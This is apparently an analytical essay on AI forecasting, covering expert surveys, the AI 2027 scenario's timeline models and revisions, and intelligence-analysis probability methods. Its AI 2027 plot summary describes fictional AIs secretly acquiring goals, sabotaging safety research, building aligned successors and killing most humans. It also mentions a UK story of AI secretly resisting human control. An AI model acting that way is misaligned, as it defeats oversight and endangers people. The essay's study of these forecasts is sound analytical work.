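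Karger and colleagues had to merge slow and moderate progress because they had asked for full ranges only for rapid progress and for the unconditional forecast. Their analysis therefore doesn't count disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about AI. This leaves out a lot, since the middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability anywhere from 17% to 60%. Based on the economists' median forecasts, I estimate that differences between scenarios account for about 5% of the variance with two scenarios and about 8.5% with all three. Using all three would still explain little of the variance, but more than the published figure suggests.

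The calculation also leaves out people whose own answers are inconsistent. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to rapid progress, with growth of 6% ± 2, but an unconditional forecast of 2.5% ± 1. The rapid scenario alone contributes more variance than the unconditional forecast allows, so the variance for the merged scenario would have to be negative. Karger and colleagues say they dropped between 11% and 21% of economists' responses for this reason, depending on the question, although the range in their table is 6% to 16%. For growth in 2025–2029, the figures in the table are 7% for economists and 22% for AI experts. People who expect rapid progress to be both likely and transformative are especially prone to this inconsistency, so leaving them out may understate the scenarios' importance.

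Finally, two people can interpret the same scenario differently. If one assumes that rapid progress barely passes the threshold and the other assumes that it goes far beyond, their growth forecasts may differ partly because they are imagining different levels of AI progress. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect. When respondents departed from the scenario texts in their written explanations, they mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

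### Timelines in the spring of 2026

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

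The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the unconditional median is around 2057. This is over two decades later than Scott Alexander's median of 2034, though his definition of AGI is less demanding.

By the same method, the experts' probability of AGI by 2039 is 20%. In February they had also given a 20% probability to rapid progress by 2030, a more demanding outcome that includes highly capable robots as well as AI that rivals the best human minds. The best-match rule may explain why the probabilities are the same even though the deadline for rapid progress is nine years earlier. Under that rule, AI that falls well short of the rapid scenario still counts as rapid progress if it is closer to that scenario than to the moderate one, whereas AGI must meet a fixed threshold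 in every occupation. The 20% for rapid progress therefore probably overstates the chance that everything in the rapid scenario will come true.

Some of the forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. LEAP asked experts to predict the length of the longest coding tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This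 is a reason to move some probability from slow progress to the faster scenarios, though more so for software than for robots.

### Major risks under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's forecasts from May and June 2026. They include the median expert's probabilities of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years.

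| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Estimating the overall risk also requires a figure for moderate progress. If that figure is between 2% and 10% by 2100, weighting the scenarios by LEAP's February medians, rescaled to total 100%, gives an overall risk between 4% and 8%. A story with rapid progress therefore describes a more dangerous world than experts expect on average, but they still think this catastrophe is unlikely in that world.

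The risk by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress, the scenarios explain only about 3% of the variance in whether the catastrophe happens. Such a small share is normal for rare events, and it doesn't make the scenario unimportant. A government would want to know that the risk was 10% rather than 2%, even though it could not predict the outcome either way.

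The gap between 2% and 10% also doesn't measure how much safer the world would become if governments slowed AI down, because weak regulation or intense competition could cause both rapid progress and higher risk. But many panelists thought speed matters directly, because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

Other questions concerned less extreme outcomes:

- **Major harm:** The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.
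- **Cybercrime:** Experts expected losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $70 billion under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress.
- **Authoritarianism:** Under rapid progress, experts gave about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two are today.
- **Government restrictions:** Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

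Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on release, because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone comparing a story with this forecast would have to check whether the government in the story acts before or after a release.

The experts also expected large benefits from rapid progress, so speed alone doesn't determine whether a scenario is good or bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median forecast of 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress.

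### Matching the UK trajectories

The UK Government Office for Science gave no probabilities for its three capability trajectories, but the trajectories resemble the scenarios in these surveys. The table pairs each trajectory with the closest scenario and gives the median expert's probability for that scenario.

| UK trajectory for 2030 | Closest scenario | Karger and colleagues | LEAP, February 2026 |
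|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows: AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow | 30% | 24% |
| Progress continues: AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Moderate | 50% | 50% |
| Progress takes off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Rapid | 10% | 20% |

The definitions differ most over robots, because the UK trajectories concern cognitive tasks, while the survey scenarios include housework, factories and driving. If AI outperforms experts at every office job in 2030 but robots still struggle with dishwashers, that world is clearly a takeoff under the UK definition, but a panel might call it moderate. Many of the survey's respondents expected cognitive abilities to advance faster than robotics, so their probability of rapid progress could understate the probability of the UK takeoff.

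The best-match rule could make it too high. AI that outperforms experts at 70% of cognitive tasks might be closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one, but it falls short of "virtually all". These two errors work in opposite directions, and the surveys don't show which is larger.

The lower levels don't match well either. In the UK's slowest trajectory, AI completes tasks that take people days, while in the slow scenario it completes half of freelance programming jobs that take eight hours. Some futures that a panel would call moderate therefore belong to the UK's slowest trajectory, so its probability may be higher than 24% to 30%.

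The 10% to 20% probability of rapid progress is thus only a starting point for estimating the likelihood of the UK takeoff trajectory. The Take-Off story is less likely than the trajectory because it also requires the leading AI to have secretly acquired the goal of resisting human control.

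## AI 2027 and its authors' probability distributions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses humans at every cognitive task by about the end of 2027. The group also published probability distributions for the main dates, so readers can compare the story with its writers' forecasts. Since then the writers have scored the story against events and revised their forecasts several times.

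Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe predictive accuracy as their goal in *AI 2027*. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

### The plot

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they help the company improve its AI software 1.5 times as fast as humans could alone. In early 2027 they can do almost all of the company's programming, and China steals the leading model. During 2027 each generation of AI helps to build a more capable one, until OpenBrain has superintelligence.

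By then the AIs have developed goals of their own. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep racing China, which is only a few months behind, and the story has a separate ending for each outcome. In the race ending, the AIs design successors that share their goals, robots build more robots, and the two governments hand over more and more control. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, and it works. Humans survive, but a few dozen executives and officials hold most of the power.

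Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to choose the most likely version of the main developments, including the date, the AIs' misalignment and the government's involvement. They filled in the details knowing that most were improbable. For example, they had to give the AIs particular goals, and thought the ones they chose were perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

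The team added the second ending partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident. They also tried to write a version that would end well even if alignment took much longer than a few months, but gave up because they could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic.

### The story's percentile in April 2025

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander described the story as roughly "an 80th percentile fast scenario". He meant that AI advances faster in it than in about 80% of futures, which puts it at the 20th percentile for arrival dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. The team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

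Lifland confirms that moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. The team finished its timelines and takeoff forecasts late in the project, so the forecasts mostly explain the writers' reasoning and influenced the plot only slightly.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, it arrives in 2027. The last column of the table interpolates between the forecasters' figures, which are rounded to whole years.

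| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Approximate percentile of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2026 | 2028 | 2040 | 30th |
| Eli Lifland | 2026 | 2030 | After 2050 | 20th |
| Three professional forecasters | 2027 | 2033 | After 2050 | 10th |

Alexander's description fits Lifland's forecast well, but it understates how fast the story would have seemed to the professional forecasters and to most experts on the LEAP panel, whose median forecast for AGI was 2050.

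### The 2025 timelines model

Lifland and Jurkovic based these dates partly on two models. The simpler one extrapolates METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. In March 2025 AI could complete 15-minute coding tasks 80% of the time, and the model's median estimate of the horizon's doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years of human work, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

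The second model starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench and adds the time needed to close the gaps between that test and real work. Lifland's median estimates included 3 months to handle large codebases and 6 months to work without outside feedback. Both models allow for AI speeding up its own development and simulate thousands of futures with different values for each assumption.

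The main criticism concerned the shape of the growth in time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling takes as long as the last, a 45% chance that each takes 10% less time, and a 10% chance that doublings slow down. If each takes 10% less time, the first lasts 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.6. However many doublings there are, the total never exceeds a fixed limit:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

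On this assumption, AI's time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever it was at the start. The table shows when it would reach Lifland's figure of 10 years, before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research. The second row shows the date if AI in March 2025 had been 60 times less capable than it was.

| Time horizon in March 2025 | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
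|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 15 seconds | July 2033 | August 2028 |

The weaker starting point delays the result by more than two years if doubling is steady, but by only four months if doubling accelerates. Critics therefore argued that the accelerating curve almost guarantees an early date, and they added that it had little evidence behind it. The original model also treated the 10% figure as certain, although the result depends heavily on it.

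Lifland answers that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. Lifland also thinks that moving from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks. These are reasonable arguments for the curve's general shape, but they don't show that it turns upwards in the 2020s rather than the 2050s. Lifland accepts that the method's two biggest weaknesses are the choice of curve and the disagreement over what time horizon full automation requires.

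### Corrections and the model of December 2025

In May 2025 Lifland revised both models in response to feedback. The largest change allowed for diminishing returns, since each improvement in software takes more research than the last. This change moved the median by 13 months in the first model and 8 months in the second. Lifland also made accelerating growth less likely at short time horizons and more likely at long ones. The table shows Lifland's forecasts before and after all the changes.

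| Model | Most likely year | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizons, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| RE-Bench and gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| RE-Bench and gaps, May 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The team later disclosed a programming error. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The team intended the figure halfway between to be 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. The error exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder arrived, and affected the median by about nine months.

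In December the team replaced both models with a single three-stage model. In the first stage, AI takes over an AI company's coding. In the second, it acquires the research judgement of the best human researchers, including skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself without human help until it reaches superintelligence or runs into limits.

With Lifland's median assumptions, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The older time-horizon model gave January 2027 when time horizons were assumed to grow faster than exponentially. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. It attributes about a year each to new estimates of the assumptions, slower expected growth in staff and computing power, and counting the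 computing power that experiments need. The team said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

In April 2025, Lifland's own median was 2030, later than either model's, because he suspected that the models contained mistakes he had not found. His forecast was therefore closer to the corrected model's than the original models' forecasts were.

### Three dates that newspapers confused

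When the new model appeared, several newspapers reported that the team had greatly delayed its forecast. Lifland complained in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the newspapers had compared different statistics.

Two of these are the mode and the median, which are one to three years apart in the table of Lifland's forecasts because the forecasts have long tails of late dates. The third is the date the model produces when every assumption has its median value, which needn't equal the median of the simulations. Suppose that AI has to pass two milestones, and that each is equally likely to take six months, one year or four years. The median for each is one year, so a run with median values takes two years. But the median total across the nine possible combinations is four and a half years, because five of them take at least that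 long.

A single run can also use only one answer to an either-or question. In the April 2025 time-horizon model, a run with median values gave January 2027 if growth accelerated and September 2028 if it was steady. The median of all the simulations was August 2027, between those two dates.

The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode, 2027, with the new model's output at Lifland's median values, and presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The Guardian and the Daily Mirror also implied that the team had once been confident about 2027. Comparing medians for AGI gives a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

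The team was partly to blame, because it had put 2027 in the title and had not displayed its medians prominently. In November 2025, it added a note to the story explaining that 2027 had been the mode.

### Scoring the story

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) measured how fast events were moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means events are keeping up with the story, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

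OpenAI's market value shows how such a calculation works. It was $300 billion when the story appeared in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October, six months after publication, so its value grew at 2/6, or 33%, of the story's pace.

If a predicted level has not yet been reached, one can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. AI 2027 had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted 13. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, still below the 85% predicted for mid-2025.

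Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the story. Coding time horizons advanced at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in a graph the team had circulated, which contained an error.

Combining the categories of prediction gave a pace of 58% to 66%, depending on the method, which Lifland and Kokotajlo summarised as about 65%. Averaging all the individual predictions instead gave 75%, but they considered this a worse measure. They also judged most of the story's qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on track.

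In AI 2027, the takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51, in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in companies' spending and hiring to slow, so they moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak measures of how useful AI is in practice. The team itself estimated that AI's speedup of AI research was only 17% of what the story had predicted. One of the writers replied that AI companies' revenue, which does reflect usefulness, had since exceeded the story's prediction. The dispute is about how to weight the metrics, which the story doesn't settle.

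By July 2026 the team had raised its estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a range of 70% to 90%. Newer data was one reason for the increase. The team had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and removing a miss as large as the one on SWE-bench would raise the average even without newer data.

The story's account of mid-2026 was less accurate than its account of 2025. In the mid-2026 account, China's government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates its computing power, which does not seem to have happened. The story's leading American company also has better security than OpenAI or Anthropic had achieved. But the story was about right that the best Chinese models would be roughly six months behind.

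### Pace and calibration

A pace of 65% means that the story was too fast on the metrics the team chose, but it doesn't show that the team was badly calibrated, because the story contains no probabilities. If the writers were right to place the story at the 20th percentile for arrival dates, there was an 80% chance that events would move more slowly, so their distributions implied a pace below 100%.

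The score isn't strong evidence of good calibration either. Revenue, benchmark scores and data centres all depend on how much investors spend on a few companies. If spending had collapsed, dozens of predictions would have failed together, so the score is closer to the result of one test than of dozens. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with stated ranges. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside the 80% intervals. Lifland's interval for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to after 2050, so that forecast could take decades to fail.

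A calibrated forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their own median will move next, so a long series of changes in one direction suggests that they are reacting too slowly to new evidence. Kokotajlo's median for AGI seems to follow this pattern from 2018 to late 2022, when it fell from about 2070 to 2027. It then rose by about three and a half years during 2025 and fell again in 2026.

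### The forecasts of 2026

The 2026 forecasts are for an automated coder, a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
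| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. New models had kept up the rapid growth of the previous two years, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change is a judgement about what the measurements mean, so another forecaster could accept the same data without making it.

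In August the team began to rely more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because the full model includes AI accelerating progress along the way.

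The team also used revenue and time horizons, and with Kokotajlo's assumptions all three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but he had chosen the assumptions for all three, and the team acknowledged that wanting to confirm existing views might have influenced such choices. The three forecasters still disagreed about how late the date could be: Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was 2030, Brendan Halstead's was 2050 and Lifland's was 2070.

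### A surprise in November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had in the past, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives a similar figure, 2^0.8, or 1.74. The 1.7 figure covers all progress, including progress from larger computers. If software accounts for half of progress, as in the 2025 model, AI must be speeding up software progress by a factor of about 2.4.

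The story reaches this level of acceleration about five months later, in the spring of 2027. In February, AI's effect on research had been one of the metrics furthest behind the story, but the later estimate put it ahead. The two estimates used different evidence, so the real change may have been smaller. Even so, a scenario's overall pace can hide very different results on individual variables.

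The team had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 in November. One such miss doesn't prove poor calibration, since events with a 4% probability should happen one time in 25. But it is strong evidence for any rival model that assigned the event a high probability. If a model had assigned it 40%, that model's credibility relative to Kokotajlo's would have increased tenfold.

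### Keeping the simulations that match

To update their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. They then looked at what happened next in those futures.

Suppose, for example, that AI's research judgement improves quickly in 200 of 1,000 simulations and slowly in the other 800. An acceleration of 1.7 appears in 30 of the quick runs and 4 of the slow ones. If that acceleration is then observed, keeping only the runs that match it leaves 34, or 3.4% of the total. Of these, 88% are quick, compared with 20% at the start. The observation changes the forecast because it is evidence about which assumptions are true. A forecaster can place a scenario on a distribution in the same way, by keeping the runs that match its early chapters and counting how many continue as the scenario does.

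In the runs that met the first condition, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is AI that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary. The team then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. This made the dates later, because in most runs that met the first condition, the speedup rose more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

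Simpler methods also gave later dates:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations matching the November estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

In their overall judgment, all the team's forecasters thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The story's AIs pass that level by about the end of 2027, so its timing is now between the 35th and 65th percentiles of these forecasts. The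 story has hardly changed since April 2025, but the distribution has moved closer to its timeline.

The filter is only as reliable as the figure it matches, and that figure is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Most of the evidence also comes from well-defined tasks. If the total is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, the figure to match is about 1.3, and many slower simulations would pass the filter.

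A better approach is to weight each simulation by how well it fits the evidence, so that a run with an acceleration of 1.4 still gets some weight. Halstead had done something similar in August, when he reweighted his simulations to match his own forecast for the automated coder. Weighting also helps when few runs match exactly, because a median based on a few unusual simulations is unreliable.

Neither method helps if the model itself is wrong, and there is reason to suspect that it is, because it gave the actual result less than a 4% chance. Suppose that before November someone had 80% confidence in the model and 20% in an alternative that gave the result a 20% chance. After the result, their confidence in the model should fall to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.04), or 44%. Filtering finds the best assumptions within the model but can't show what the alternative would predict. Lifland and colleagues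 investigated why their model had failed and reached no firm conclusion, so the February date deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the team had moved in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also argued that forecasters should have made a large part of this change months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing faster progress.

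### AI 2040, a story with a different purpose

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to limit AI development and verify each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies publish their research, and AI stays at about the level of top human experts for several years while researchers work on alignment. This gives the world time that the writers could not plausibly fit into the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

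Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes Plan A as a wish list, so a pace score like the one for AI 2027 would be a poor test of it. If governments never sign an agreement like the one in the scenario, the scenario will have failed to persuade them, but its writers will not have made a forecasting error.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the writers gave Plan A "or something like it" a probability of 5% to 20%. That range covers a class of scenarios. The story's specific details, such as 8% of Americans still having jobs in 2036–37, are much less likely. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. Multiplying the 5% to 20% range by the remaining 85% gives a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

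A low probability is not by itself a reason to reject a plan. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on humans under current conditions, so a 15% risk would be a large improvement. The team's forecasts of arrival dates assume that nobody slows AI down, so judging how likely superintelligence is to arrive in 2040 requires a distribution that includes the chance of an international agreement.

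The main doubts about Plan A are political. One reader of the announcement argued that Plan A requires politicians to accept by 2028 that AI policy is inseparable from competition with China, which most of them don't believe. The same reader asked why the American government doesn't take over the AI companies in the story, since it would have the legal means and strong political reasons. If it did, it might still reach an agreement with China, and forecasters would have to decide whether that counts as something like Plan A.

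## Intelligence analysis and the RAND and Metaculus method

Since the 1950s, intelligence agencies have tried to attach likelihoods to their written judgements about the future. Their analysts also look for indicators, observable events more likely in one scenario than in another. In 2026 RAND and Metaculus published a method that turns indicators into forecasting questions and uses the answers to judge which scenario is unfolding.

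### Words for odds

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who belonged to the board that reviewed such estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent had about 65% in mind, but the official had assumed much less. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

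Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that gave each of five phrases a numerical range. Their first attempt had 11 phrases, but intelligence evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. They also wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban expressions like "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought this gave language a false precision. Kent conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning of a carefully chosen word, and he gave up on an official glossary.

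US agencies adopted one after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, these two failures led Congress to demand in 2004 that analysts express uncertainty properly. The agencies responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. The table compares Kent's ranges with those in the directive's 2015 version, *Analytic Standards*, issued by ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence.

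| Directive 203 | Range | Kent's closest phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

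An event with a 90% chance is "almost certain" in Kent's table but only "very likely" in the directive, so the words are of little use without the right table. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief complains that the official scale is cumbersome and that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use it, meaning they do so less than 30% of the time. The directive includes neither that phrase nor that range.

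Ranges also discard information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and found that rounding them to ranges like these made them less accurate. The loss on one forecast is usually small. If a well-calibrated forecaster believes 56% and the reader takes "likely" to mean 67.5%, the middle of its range, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.115², or 0.013. The lost information can matter much more for rare disasters. Under the directive, "almost no chance" would cover both of the LEAP experts' figures for an AI catastrophe under rapid progress, 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050.

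The directive separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst can give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads with high confidence, but might give a secret AI project a 50% chance of success with low confidence because the only evidence is one unreliable report. A second report could easily move that estimate to 20% or 80%. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since a reader could take "high confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is very likely.

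### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The directive also requires analysts to consider alternative explanations. A standard technique for this is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. The analyst removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks how far the result depends on a few pieces of evidence and lists indicators to watch for.

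Because ACH ignores positive ratings, it can rank a poorly supported explanation above a well-supported one. Suppose an AI company postpones a model, and analysts want to know whether a safety problem or a chip shortage caused the delay. Four pieces of evidence strongly support the safety explanation and one strongly contradicts it. The chip explanation has one weak contradiction and almost no support. The safety explanation scores −2 and the chip explanation scores −1, so ACH ranks the chip shortage first. The technique also has no step for base rates, such as how often each cause has delayed a model before.

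Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half to learn and use it. Each analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each. The correct probabilities were 46% for the most likely tribe and 31% for the next. The last two rows of the table come from a separate analysis of the same experiment.

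| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Ranked two or more tribes equally | 80% | 19% |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

Random guessing would have picked the right tribe 25% of the time. The differences in accuracy and in the totals were not statistically significant, but with 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. ACH made analysts much better at judging which evidence was informative, but it did not make their probabilities more accurate. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the negative ratings, so the results are better evidence of how ACH works in practice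 than of how it would work if everyone followed the rule.

Simple arithmetic helped far more. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. The adjustment subtracts the same amount from each probability where possible, so 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Anyone who collects probabilities for mutually exclusive scenarios can adjust and average them in the same way.

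Other tests of ACH are also discouraging. Lehner and colleagues (2008), as described by Dhami and colleagues, tested only 24 people and found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in those without experience of analysis but not in those with it. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 participants received evidence of varying reliability, and those who used ACH gave no more coherent probabilities than those who didn't. The British experiment supplied all four hypotheses, so it couldn't test whether ACH helps analysts think of possibilities they would otherwise miss. That may be ACH's most useful function for someone writing scenarios.

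### From indicators to forecasting questions

In the early 1960s, US intelligence listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede an attack by the Soviet Union or China. Such lists depend on people recognising the signs. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) points out that people who have imagined a scenario are quicker to see evidence of it, and that analysts often misjudge which current events will matter.

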